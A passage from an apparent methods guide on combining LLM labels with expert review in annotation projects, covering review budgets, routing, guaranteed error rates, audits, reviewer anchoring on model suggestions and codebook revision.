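To set the review budget, the project measures the model's accuracy on a small human-labelled sample, then has people review a share of the data equal to the error rate. If the model is 88.5% accurate, people review 11.5% of the items. This would be just enough to correct every error if the criticizer flagged only wrong labels.

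Real criticizers are far from that. The number of reviewed items equals the number of errors, so the counts Lin and colleagues report give the share of all errors that people had a chance to correct.

| Task | Share of items reviewed | Errors found by random review | Errors found when GPT-4o checks itself | Errors found with the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medical images | 30% | 30% | 57% | 60% |
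| Emotion in tweets | 18% | 18% | 48% | 49% |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 34% | 39% | 53% |

About half of the errors remained after the review. When GPT-4o checked its own irony labels, it did barely better than picking tweets at random, and another model did clearly better. Lin and colleagues suggest using the most accurate model as the annotator and the second most accurate as the criticizer, which worked best across their datasets.

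They also recommend adding a buffer to the budget. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap between classifiers trained on these labels and classifiers trained on human labels in four of six datasets, and narrowed it in the other two. Matching classifier performance is a weaker standard than correct labels, because a classifier can learn well from data with some errors. Those errors would still be a problem for someone who wants to count ironic tweets.

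ACT's budget rule is easy to apply but ignores costs. In the example with 10,000 items, it would send 1,155 doubtful items to experts and leave 751 errors. With a buffer equal to a tenth of the dataset, it would send 2,155 items and leave about 565 errors. The cost comparison gave 1,500 items when an error cost $10 and 4,000 when it cost $50. The budget rule is a reasonable starting point for a team that doesn't know what an error costs, but prices matter more when real experts do the work. Lin and colleagues' estimate of $600 instead of $4,000 for 50,000 images assumes human labels at eight cents each.

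### Routing label by label

When a codebook has many labels, a team can also divide the work by label, because a model may be reliable on some and poor on others. Liu and colleagues placed 49 of their 72 codes in four categories, based on how much people and models overlapped on each code and which of them the blind verifier preferred where they differed.

| Category | Codes | Criterion | Examples |
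|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable | 6 | Overlap above 0.40, and the verifier accepts the models' uses about as often as people's, or more often | Grading, Special Education (IEP) |
| Model-assisted | 16 | Overlap of 0.20 to 0.40, and the verifier accepts enough of the models' uses | People review the low-confidence cases |
| Better left to the model | 12 | Low overlap, and the verifier prefers the models' uses | Inquiry and Deep Questions, Research and Source Analysis |
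| Requiring humans | 15 | The verifier accepts people's uses two to five times as often as the models' | Tiered Scaffolding, Generate Summative Assessments |

Two of the six automatable codes, on learning standards and English language learners, still need light review. The other 23 codes have no category.

The 12 codes left to the model are unusual because someone who looked only at agreement would have given them to people. For Research and Source Analysis, the verifier accepted 62% of the models' disputed uses of the code and 33% of people's. Other projects can reuse the procedure but not the list of codes, because there was only one verifier and there were few disputed cases per code. Unit Planning, for example, counts as automatable although the verifier saw only three disputed human uses of it.

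Label-level routing also saves less reading than you'd expect from the number of codes, because an expert responsible for 15 codes doesn't know in advance which messages need them. If the model applies a code too freely, as with tiered scaffolding, the expert can read only the flagged messages and remove the incorrect labels. If the model tends to miss a code, the expert has to read every message or accept the omissions.

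In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) used both the label and the type of item to decide which scores to take from ChatGPT. They studied 265 proposed code changes in which programmers had shared their conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the programmers' prompts from 0 to 2 on context, specificity and verification (whether the prompt gives a way to check the answer). Two researchers scored 80 of the prompts without seeing ChatGPT's scores, then settled their differences. The weighted kappa between ChatGPT's scores and their agreed scores was 0.53 for context, 0.43 for specificity and 0.32 for verification. For verification, it was 0.67 where the programmer had not used ChatGPT's code and about zero for the other three types of outcome. Sserunjogi and colleagues accepted ChatGPT's scores only for the combinations of label and outcome with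 good enough agreement, and had people score the rest.

This division has two problems. Some of the differences between combinations are probably noise, because each type of outcome had only 13 to 27 double-checked prompts and the two researchers had often disagreed before discussion. More seriously, the study divided the work by outcome and then used the scores to explain those same outcomes. ChatGPT scored context 0.45 points lower than people did on average, so if people score the prompts behind one outcome and ChatGPT scores those behind another, the scores could differ even if the prompts were equally good. A project shouldn't use the variable it wants to explain to decide who labels an item.

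Item-level and label-level routing work well together. Ahmed and colleagues propose first using agreement between models to drop unsuitable tasks, then using the model's confidence to choose items from the remaining tasks. When the task was to judge whether two descriptions of a piece of code were similar, an LLM could replace one annotator on half of the items without a statistically significant change in agreement. Each item had three human ratings, so this would save about a sixth of the human ratings.

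### Methods that guarantee an error rate

Many projects accept every model label with confidence above a fixed cut-off, such as 90%, but this doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method for calculating the cut-off from the error rate a project can tolerate.

1. Draw items at random from the dataset and have experts label them.
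2. For each possible cut-off, use this sample to estimate what share of the whole dataset would have a wrong label if the model kept every item above it.
3. Replace each estimate with an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true share exceeds at most 5% of the time.
4. Lower the cut-off as far as possible while the bound stays within the tolerated rate, and send everything below it to experts.

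The finished dataset then has a 95% probability of staying within the tolerated error rate. Candès and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence, with the tolerated error rate set at 5%. Each cell below gives the share of items that needed no expert label, followed by the error rate in the finished dataset. For the new method, 95% of 1,000 trials had an error rate below the one shown.

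| Task | Model alone | Keep labels above 90% confidence | Keep labels above 95% confidence | Guaranteed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 100%, 24.8% | 63%, 10.1% | 25%, 0.8% | 28%, 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 100%, 18.6% | 50%, 7.1% | 3%, 0.1% | 18%, 3.8% |
| Political bias of articles | 100%, 37.7% | 18%, 3.0% | 8%, 1.1% | 14%, 4.1% |

The 90% cut-off broke the limit on two tasks, and the 95% cut-off was needlessly strict on all three. On political bias, the 90% cut-off happened to beat the guaranteed method on both counts, but nobody could have known that without expert labels.

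The savings are modest because GPT-4o's confidence didn't separate right from wrong labels very well. Poor confidence scores mean that experts have to label more, but the guarantee still holds. On political bias, choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and using a newly trained uncertainty score raised the saving from 14% to 42%.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) instead limits errors among the labels the model keeps, not across the whole dataset. It starts with a cheap model such as Mistral-7B and passes a comparison between two answers to a stronger model only when the cheap one is unsure. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this procedure guaranteed more than 80% agreement while labeling almost 80% of the comparisons. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. In the example with 10,000 items,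 keeping the clear and middling groups gives an error rate of 6.5% among kept items, but those errors are only 5.6% of the dataset. The same division would therefore meet a 6% limit on the whole dataset but fail a 6% limit on kept items.

#### What the guarantees assume

**The method assumes that the expert labels are right.** Candès and colleagues count any difference from the expert as a model error. Suppose the labels are yes/no and an expert who is right 95% of the time checks the 6,000 clear items, on which the model is right 97% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will differ on 7.7% of items, so the method would count about 462 errors instead of the actual 180. If the expert labels were perfect, a 5% error limit would let the model keep about 8,130 of the 10,000 items, before any allowance for sampling error. With this expert's labels, it could keep only about 6,200.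 Here the expert's mistakes only waste money. But if the expert and the model misread items in the same way, the method will count too few errors and the guarantee will fail.

**The guarantee requires a random sample and final model labels.** The experts' sample has to come from the dataset that the guarantee covers. If a team improves its prompt after seeing the sample, it needs a new sample, because the model's new labels may fit the original sample better than the rest of the dataset.

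**The upper bound is valid.** *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states this condition in its summary of the method. The simplest bound adds a multiple of the standard error to the sample's error rate. This works for large samples, but the bound can be too low when the sample contains few errors. Candès and colleagues used a more cautious bound for the tasks above.

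As with the alternative annotator test, a good average can hide the model's failures on a rare label or for one group of speakers. A project that cares about either needs a separate error limit for it, checked on its own sample.

### Auditing the labels that nobody reviewed

Routing sends experts only the items that look doubtful, so they never see the model's confident errors. A project therefore also needs experts to label a random sample of the items left to the model, preferably without seeing the model's labels.

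The size of the audit depends on the error rate it has to detect. If a share *p* of the kept labels is wrong, a random sample of *n* of them contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of catching at least one error, *n* has to be about 3/*p*.

| Share of kept labels that are wrong | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
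| 1% | 299 |

If auditors check 100 items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, though it may not be zero.

An audit usually has to test whether the error rate is higher than planned. Finding one error is informative only if the project expected none. Suppose the plan assumes a 3% error rate and the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 6%, the team has to audit about 260 items. Detecting a rate of 5% takes about 540, and detecting 4% takes about 2,000. An audit of a few hundred items can therefore catch a doubling of the error rate, but not a small increase.

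When the auditor's label differs from the model's, a second expert should look at the item. Otherwise, the auditor's own mistakes could make the model's 3% error rate look like 7.7%, as the comparison on clear items showed.

Even after a bad result, giving the kept items to experts may not be worth the money. If the model turned out to have a 6% error rate on the clear items, experts with a 5% error rate would improve on it by only one percentage point, which would justify $2 per item only if an error cost more than $200. It is better to read the errors first, because if most of them involve one label or one kind of text, experts can take just those items.

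Rare labels need a separate audit. If 1% of items should get a code and the model misses half of them, only one item in 200 has this error, and the team would have to check about 600 random items to have a good chance of seeing one. Checking the items the model gave the code is much less work, but it finds only false positives.

A team that audits several labels also has to divide its experts' time between them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that estimates many averages from AI predictions and a limited number of human labels. The best number of human labels for each average is proportional to:

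√(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

The remaining variance is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. A task with four times as much of it should get twice as many labels. Ye and colleagues' method estimates the variances as the labels arrive. On a real survey with 68 questions, it matched the precision of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer labels. That saving is small, so an equal split is a sensible default unless the labels differ greatly in importance or cost.

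### When the model or the data change

An audit covers one model, one prompt and one body of text. Ye and colleagues warn that reliability estimates from a pilot may not hold for new populations, prompts or models, and a guaranteed error rate doesn't either. The right check to run after a change depends on which of these changed.

If the provider replaces the model, the team can run the new version on items that already have careful reference labels. Only the items whose labels change help show which version is better. Suppose 30 of 500 labels change. If the new version corrects 12 errors and introduces 18, the difference could easily be chance. If it corrects 5 and introduces 25, it is almost certainly worse. The team also has to set the confidence cut-off again, because the models in Liu and colleagues' study used the confidence scale in very different ways.

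The model version changed partway through Sserunjogi and colleagues' study, so ChatGPT 5.1 scored 222 prompts and ChatGPT 5.2 scored the other 43. They compared both versions with the human scores and saw no systematic difference. However, people had scored only 80 of the 265 prompts. If those 80 were split between the versions in the same proportion as the full set, ChatGPT 5.2 scored about 13 of them, which is enough to detect a very large change but not a moderate one. Where the provider allows it, fixing the model version for the whole project avoids this problem.

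When new texts arrive, reference items from the old texts are of little use for estimating the model's error rate. A model that labels reports of street protests well may do badly when the news turns to online campaigns. The team needs a random sample from the new batch, and should estimate the error rate for that batch separately before adding it to the rest.

For data that arrive continuously, Qin and colleagues mix items with known labels into the work without telling the annotators, human or machine, which ones they are. The system tracks each annotator's error rate on these hidden items and never uses them as examples in a prompt. The error rates give an early warning when an annotator gets worse. They can't reveal a change in the incoming texts unless some of the hidden items are recent, so the team has to keep sending a few new, randomly chosen items to experts for labeling.

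## How experts are influenced by the labels they review

Suppose an expert and a model, working separately, give the same label to 70% of items. If the expert instead corrects the model's labels, they will usually change fewer than 30% of them, because people lean toward a label they see before judging the item themselves. This is a form of anchoring, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

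Anchoring can affect even careful reviewers. Someone who labels from scratch looks for the label in the codebook that fits best, while a reviewer decides whether the label on the screen is acceptable. On an ambiguous item, two labels may both be acceptable, so a careful reviewer can approve one they would not have chosen. Reviewing also makes it harder to notice a missing code, because the reviewer has no label to check.

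### Why reviewed labels flatter the model

Let *a* be the share of items on which the model matches an expert who hasn't seen its label, and *s* the share of the remaining items on which the expert accepts the model's label after seeing it. If the expert never abandons a label that matched the model's, the model's score against the reviewed labels is:

agreement after review = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

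With *a* at 70% and *s* at one half, the score is 85%, which is 15 points above *a* even though the model's labels haven't changed. Some of that gain may be deserved, since the expert will sometimes replace their own mistake with the model's correct label, but the score doesn't show how much.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect before LLMs existed. Five linguistics students, with two months of training and months of practice, labelled the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser (a program that does the same analysis). One parser scored 82.3% against the labels made from scratch, 84.4% against the other parser's corrected output, and 89.2% against its own corrected output.

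The corrected labels were also worse. Where they differed from the human ones, a fifth student, not knowing the source of either, preferred the human version about 60% of the time. To prevent passive approval, reviewers had to delete a mark beside each word to approve it, but they were still biased toward the labels they were shown.

### An experiment with LLM suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested LLM suggestions on a task that requires interpretation. The researchers took 200 quotes from each of two collections of recorded community conversations, one from New York about vaccine decisions during the pandemic and one from Boston about local problems. In each version of the experiment, five crowd workers labelled each quote, for a total of over 7,000 annotations from 410 people.

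A control group in each city saw no suggestions. Three other New York groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as AI-generated, and one as options already highlighted on the form. Another New York group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B, and a Boston group saw one from GPT-4. A label counted if at least three of the five workers chose it. The table gives the New York results for GPT-4, with ranges across the three formats. The F1 score and the label count in the right-hand column come from the plain list.

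| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three workers chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Seconds per quote | 54 | 66 to 79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 rose only because the human labels it was scored against changed. Llama's F1 rose just as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers had seen Llama's labels. The change in human labels would also affect a study of the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination when workers labeled without suggestions, but it tied for second most common when they saw suggestions.

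Majority voting probably magnified the effect. If every suggested label had the same chance of being chosen, raising each worker's chance of choosing it from 45% to 70% would raise the majority's rate from 41% to 84%. The workers also agreed with each other more because they had seen the same list, and a project could easily mistake that agreement for better quality.

Workers who saw the suggestions took longer, possibly because they also had to rate them. They reported understanding the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. Marking the list as AI output made little difference to how many suggestions people accepted.

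The suggested labels were not necessarily worse. The unassisted workers often disagreed, and the experiment had no expert labels to settle who was right. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted workers, so suggestions from either model would tend to shift people's labels in a similar direction.

### Evidence from experts

Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence. The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an estimate from an image-recognition model on the screen. In their second estimates, they gave nearly as much weight to the model's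 number (0.44) as to their own first estimate (0.55).

When the experts had no time limit, the model's assistance reduced their mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the clinical decision depends on whether the figure is above 25%, and in 67 of 560 assisted estimates the expert switched to the model's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some would have happened anyway, since people rarely give the same estimate twice, but how many is unknown because no group repeated the task without the model. A ten-second limit didn't make the harmful switches more common, but estimates made under it were less accurate. More experienced participants relied on the model less.

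Experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong ratings in an earlier experiment, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated the mammograms they were reading. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

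*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinics, found no such influence. Doctors who had received an LLM's report on a patient wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that they didn't copy the reports wholesale, but writing notes after seeing a patient is very different from approving a label, and the comparison can't show how the doctors responded to a wrong suggestion.

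### Trained coders and terrorism reports

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2026) is a closer match to most annotation projects. Gu, Li and colleagues worked with the Global Terrorism Database, whose coders have a background in political violence, at least a master's degree and weeks of supervised practice. The coders first group news articles that describe the same attack, then record facts about it, such as the location, the perpetrator and the number of people killed.

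Working alone, GPT-4o mini exactly reproduced only 203 of the experts' 371 groups of articles at the first stage. At the second stage, it agreed with coders who hadn't seen its answers on about 55% of the facts, which wasn't significantly lower than the agreement between separate teams of coders. When coders could see its answers for 212 groups, they finished 25% faster and used 60% to 67% of the suggestions. They used the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40% of the time, partly because the prompt didn't specify how precise a location should be.

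A rise from 55% to between 60% and 67% means that coders adopted the suggestion in roughly 11% to 27% of the cases where they would otherwise have given a different answer. This estimate may be too high, because a strict comparison also counts cases where the suggestion differed from the coder's own answer only in wording. The suggestions seem to have influenced coders less than in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, which makes sense for trained people recording facts they can look up. The coders also agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions, but that could come from better answers or from anchoring.

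The main danger was that models invented information. In a test of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4 supplied an answer for 533 of the 726 facts that the experts had marked as unavailable. A reviewer would see a plausible casualty figure where the field should be blank, and would have to search every article to confirm that none contained it. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the basic prompt left out the codebook's definitions. Gu and colleagues found that adding them improved accuracy on six of the nine facts.

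### What a high confirmation rate shows

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used expert review to check a reference dataset drawn from 23 clinical trial protocols, the long documents that set out how a trial will run. For each piece of information, GPT-5 received one answer from a human annotator and two from other models, with their sources hidden. It then chose or wrote the final answer and rated its confidence.

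Two experts divided the 40 lowest-confidence answers between them and confirmed 35 (87%). Both experts reviewed another 24 randomly chosen answers and confirmed them all. Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that the dataset is about as accurate as one that two people labelled independently.

That conclusion depends on whether the experts answered before they saw GPT-5's decision. GPT-5 was not told the sources of the answers, but the paper describes no similar precaution for the reviewers, who were asked to confirm or reject its decision. If the reviewers would have agreed with GPT-5 on 75% of the doubtful items without seeing its decisions, and accepted its answer on half of the rest after seeing it, they would have confirmed 87.5%. The result is therefore compatible with a much lower rate of independent agreement.

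In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the political scientists agreed with each other on only 60% of the texts where the models disagreed. Those were yes/no labels, so the comparison is loose, but 87% agreement on the items where GPT-5's confidence was lowest looks high for independent judgments. The items may have been easier than the low confidence suggested, or the reviewers may have anchored on the labels they were shown.

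The samples were also small. Even without anchoring, 24 confirmations out of 24 would be consistent with an error rate of 12%, and 35 out of 40 with a true confirmation rate anywhere from 74% to 94%.

Counting corrections has the same weakness. *ROBoto2* (2025), a tool for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, shows experts all of the model's output and records every change they make. Its developers acknowledge that they can't tell from the number of changes how far the output influenced the answers experts left unchanged.

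### Four ways to limit or measure anchoring

| Method | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, see the model's label later | A full human label for every item, plus time to settle differences | Reviewers may still abandon a right answer |
| Show two conflicting answers | At least one more model run | Both answers can be wrong, and shared errors go unseen |
| Keep a blind subset | Full labelling of a few hundred items | Measures anchoring but doesn't correct the other labels |
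| Plant known errors | Items with certain answers, and time spent reviewing them | Obvious errors make reviewers look too careful |

Annotators can avoid anchoring on a model's labels by judging each item before anyone consults the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used this method at Duolingo to label what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. A senior expert then examined a selection of the disagreements between the annotators and the model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. That rule limits anchoring at the second step. A project that stores both the first and final labels can also count how often the model's output led someone to change a label.

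Gao and colleagues didn't compare having experts label first with showing them the model's labels from the start, so the benefit of labeling first is plausible but unmeasured. Labeling first also gives up most of the time that the model's help could save. It makes most sense for labels that require interpretation and for any label that will later be used to score the model.

**Showing two answers.** In Yi's study of the French medical directory, reviewers saw only the fields on which two models disagreed, with both readings side by side and the differing characters highlighted. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept, but didn't test it. Berzak and colleagues' results give some indirect support. Judges preferred the human label about 80% of the time when a reviewer had approved one parser's label and the other parser disagreed, but only 52% to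 58% of the time when both parsers gave the approved label. Checking for disagreement between the parsers would therefore have flagged many of the worst approvals.

On one test page with 380 fields, two pairs of models and two reviewers reduced the word error rate from 4–14% to 3.0% for one pair and 0.8% for the other. A final reviewer, who was one of the first two, compared the results and reduced the error rate to 0.3%. Reviewers can still be anchored when they see two different answers, if both are wrong. In one of the remaining errors, the models in one pair read a name as "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the reviewer chose the first, but the reference was "Taibout". The other pair had agreed on "Taitbout", so the final comparison didn't catch the mistake.

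When Yi later used the method on 60 columns of the directory, a check of one agreed field per column found no errors. Because the check covered only 60 fields, the error rate among agreed fields could still be as high as 5%.

A pipeline can measure anchoring by having experts label a random subset of the items blind, without seeing any model output. Suppose the model matches the experts on 85% of 200 reviewed items and 70% of 200 blind ones. The 15-point difference estimates the effect of anchoring, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Both sets have to come from the same pool, because if experts review only doubtful items, the difference also reflects how hard those items are.

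*SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) had two graduate annotators grade the relevance of 300 items on a three-level scale, without seeing each other's grades or any model's. They agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa 0.965). They matched the LLM's exact grade less often, though nearly all the differences were of one level. Because the annotators had not seen the LLM's grades, those grades could not have influenced theirs and hidden this difference.

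The project can plant known errors by replacing some model labels with wrong ones, then count how many the reviewer catches, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors and finds 40 real ones, the 80% catch rate implies about 50 real errors in total, so about ten remain. With only 30 planted errors, the number remaining could be anywhere from about 4 to 24. The calculation assumes planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so it is better to reuse mistakes a model has actually made than to assign wrong labels at random. Reviewers who notice many absurd labels will also become more suspicious than in normal work.

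Showing the model's reasons is a less dependable remedy, although many pipelines do it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Where assistance helps

People working alone also make mistakes, and models can catch some of them. In Gao and colleagues' data, when the original annotators marked an attribute as present, they were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall was often only about 0.5. For example, they had overlooked that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggests a vegetarian speaker. The low recall understates how well the annotators did, because the sample favoured items on which the model had disagreed with them and the guidelines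 had changed since they did the work.

Babaeipour and colleagues tested LLM assistance with 13 clinical research coordinators, who extracted information from one protocol by hand and from another with a spreadsheet that an LLM system had filled in. The median time they reported fell from 150 minutes by hand to 90 with assistance. Scores for information about adverse events, which is often scattered through a protocol, rose from 46 to 76 out of 100. Scores for the criteria for joining a trial, which are usually in a single list, fell slightly, from 97 to 94. When working by hand, coordinators left difficult fields blank, and one typed the drug name "TPI 28" instead of "TPI 287". LLMs helped create the reference answers and also did the scoring, so the measured gain may be overstated, but the blank fields and the mistyped name are errors regardless of the scoring method.

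Using an LLM may not save time even for this kind of work. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a small randomised trial, people extracted data from research papers about 23% faster with an LLM, but the difference was not statistically significant. All answers were correct with and without the LLM.

Assistance therefore seems most useful when the answer is somewhere in a long document and the reviewer can check it quickly, ideally because the model cites the passage. When a label requires interpretation, a project can still use the model to find omissions. The expert labels the item first and then sees only the codes that the model would add. This takes less time than reviewing every difference and preserves the expert's first answer as an independent label. If the model keeps suggesting the same addition, it is better for the expert to revise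 the codebook than to keep correcting individual labels.

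## Using expert time to improve the codebook

An expert who adds a missing rule to the codebook can change thousands of labels at once instead of correcting them one at a time. Suppose an expert can check 60 doubtful items in an hour and correct the 20 that have the wrong label. If the expert instead spends the hour on a rule that corrects 1% of all labels in the dataset but makes 0.4% wrong, the net gain is 0.6%, or 6 labels in a dataset of 1,000 and 300 in one of 50,000. The two approaches break even at about 3,300 items, so a small project may do better to correct individual labels.

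A new rule can help only if the codebook causes some of the errors. It often does, because trained coders settle many cases in discussion and never write the answers down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* cites a codebook on how governments claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43.

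### A missing rule and its repair

In the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, the definition of an assassination requires deliberate targeting, but a clarification also applies the label when someone finds a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. If police find an unidentified man shot dead, with no suspect or motive, the report fits the clarification but not the definition. An annotator who relies on the clarification will mislabel every such report. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 30% of the reports that belonged under "Other" as assassinations.

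The repair is to add the missing condition: a body with signs of violence counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that someone singled out the victim. A near-miss example, which resembles the category but lacks one required condition, can then show where the boundary lies. The entry might include a pair like this (both reports are invented):

| Report | Label |
|---|---|
| Gunmen asked for a councillor by name and shot him at his door. | Assassination |
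| Police found a man's body with bullet wounds beside a canal. Nobody knows who he was or why he died. | Other (near miss: no sign that anyone targeted him) |

Both men died of gunshot wounds, so the pair directs attention to the targeting.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* tested the new condition, together with a clearer entry for "Other", on 1,045 new reports. F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Macro F1 across all 12 categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, partly because recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%, even though that entry had not changed. A new rule can therefore worsen results for other labels, and a test that covers only the targeted label will miss this.

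Some recurring errors don't call for a new rule. The same study reviewed five to ten errors of each kind and revised the codebook only if most of them came from the same defect in a specific clause. It did not change the entry on government attacks because near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, and no wording could reproduce that inconsistency. Some disagreements also require a domain expert to decide what the concept covers, such as whether killing the wrong person by mistake is an assassination, even if a model can draft the wording.

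### Three ways to ask two experts

He et al. compared ways of getting missing rules from the two mathematics teachers who had built the tutoring codebook. They started with the early version from January 2026, which six models had used to label 6,595 messages the experts had never seen. High vote entropy identified the messages where the models interpreted the codebook differently. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised the codebook with one of three kinds of help from the experts.

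In the editing condition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed new wording based only on the models' disagreements. Each expert then accepted, rejected or edited its proposals for six of the 12 labels.

In the question condition, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring ambiguities and wrote six questions about each of 12 other labels, such as what a message must contain for the label to apply and when a neighbouring label applies instead. Each expert answered 36 questions without seeing the messages they were based on.

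In the labelling condition, each expert labelled 60 disputed messages and gave a reason for every label, without seeing what the models had chosen. GPT-5.6 Sol used the 120 labels and reasons to revise 24 entries, and its instructions allowed only rules that came from those reasons.

The six models then labelled 4,032 other messages with each version of the codebook. The accuracy figures are averages over eight ways of combining the models' labels, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene.

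| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | Weighted F1 on the ten labels that divided the models most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | – | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol revises alone | None | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Experts edit its proposals | 53 minutes | 52.0% or 53.7% | 0.263 or 0.346 |
| Experts answer questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% | 0.356 to 0.526 |
| Experts label cases with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.568 |
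| Experts' own final version, July 2026 | About 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.429 |

The editing result was 52.0% when the labels that the experts did not review kept their initial wording, and 53.7% when they took GPT-5.6 Sol's. The range for questions covers four versions. The best one gave GPT-5.6 Sol a summary of the ambiguities and let it revise all 25 entries that the answers touched on, instead of only the 12 that the questions were about.

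Editing probably failed because GPT-5.6 Sol had to guess which side of each boundary the experts would choose, and the experts may have anchored on its guesses. The experts also spent only a third as long on editing as on the other tasks.

A mistake in the prompt may also have contributed. The codebook has one field for borderline messages that qualify for a label and another for similar messages that don't, and the prompt for the proposals swapped their descriptions. The weakest of the four question versions also used the swapped descriptions.

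Reviewing a model's suggestions can work better when the codebook has an obvious gap. In *Co-DETECT* (2025), GPT-4.1 flags texts that the codebook doesn't cover well, DeepSeek-R1 groups them into proposed rules, and the user decides which to add. The original codebook had led GPT-4.1 to miss almost all positive emotions, and one round of this process raised its F1 for them from 0.03 to 0.33. On two other tasks, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.04.

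Replacing the experts altogether did not work. In an earlier test on 586 tutoring messages, He and colleagues tried two automatic methods of improving prompts, treating labels the models agreed on as correct. Accuracy fell from 55.0% with the initial codebook to 48.7% with one method and 51.2% with the other. They also had two copies of GPT-4o debate the 336 early messages on which the experts had first disagreed, each starting from a different expert's label. The debates reached the experts' eventual decision about half the time. Choosing between the two labels at random would do about as well if the experts always settled on one of them.

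### Three hours or six months?

Both experts had finished the project before the experiment began, and each estimated having spent about 300 hours on it. The three hours of labelling let them pass on what they had learned, so we can't conclude that three hours can replace six months of work on a codebook. Experts new to the data might give less consistent reasons, and nobody has tested how much worse the result would be.

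The experts had also labelled the 4,032 test messages during those six months. GPT-5.6 Sol never saw these messages, but the experts' reasons could reflect decisions they had made when labelling them. This matters little if the aim is to reproduce these two experts' judgments, but it means the test can't show whether other experts would prefer the new codebook.

The order of the tasks favoured labelling with reasons. Both experts edited proposals first, answered questions next and labelled cases last, with one to two weeks between tasks. They gave the questions the top rating for revealing distinctions they hadn't considered, and one wrote that the quality of their responses had changed as they worked. Labelling's 4.4-point lead over the best question version may therefore come partly from what the experts learned while answering the questions.

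A seven-point difference from the experts' own codebook is large for a sample of this size, so chance in the choice of test messages is a less likely explanation. The main uncertainty is whether the result would hold for other experts and subjects, because the study covers only one project.

With the best codebook, 35% of the labels didn't match the experts' labels. Experts gave several labels to 6.1% of the messages, and counting any of those as correct would raise accuracy to at most 71%.

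For comparison, the experts had initially agreed on 59% of the early messages. If each expert's label had been adopted in half of the disagreements, each would have matched the final labels about 80% of the time. This suggests the models are roughly 9 to 15 points behind an individual expert, although the comparison uses different messages and each expert helped to set the reference. A clearer codebook could widen the gap by raising agreement between experts. In *Tutor Move Taxonomy*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) report that kappa between the same two experts rose from 0.65 to 0.78 after they clarified their definitions.

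### Revising without reference labels

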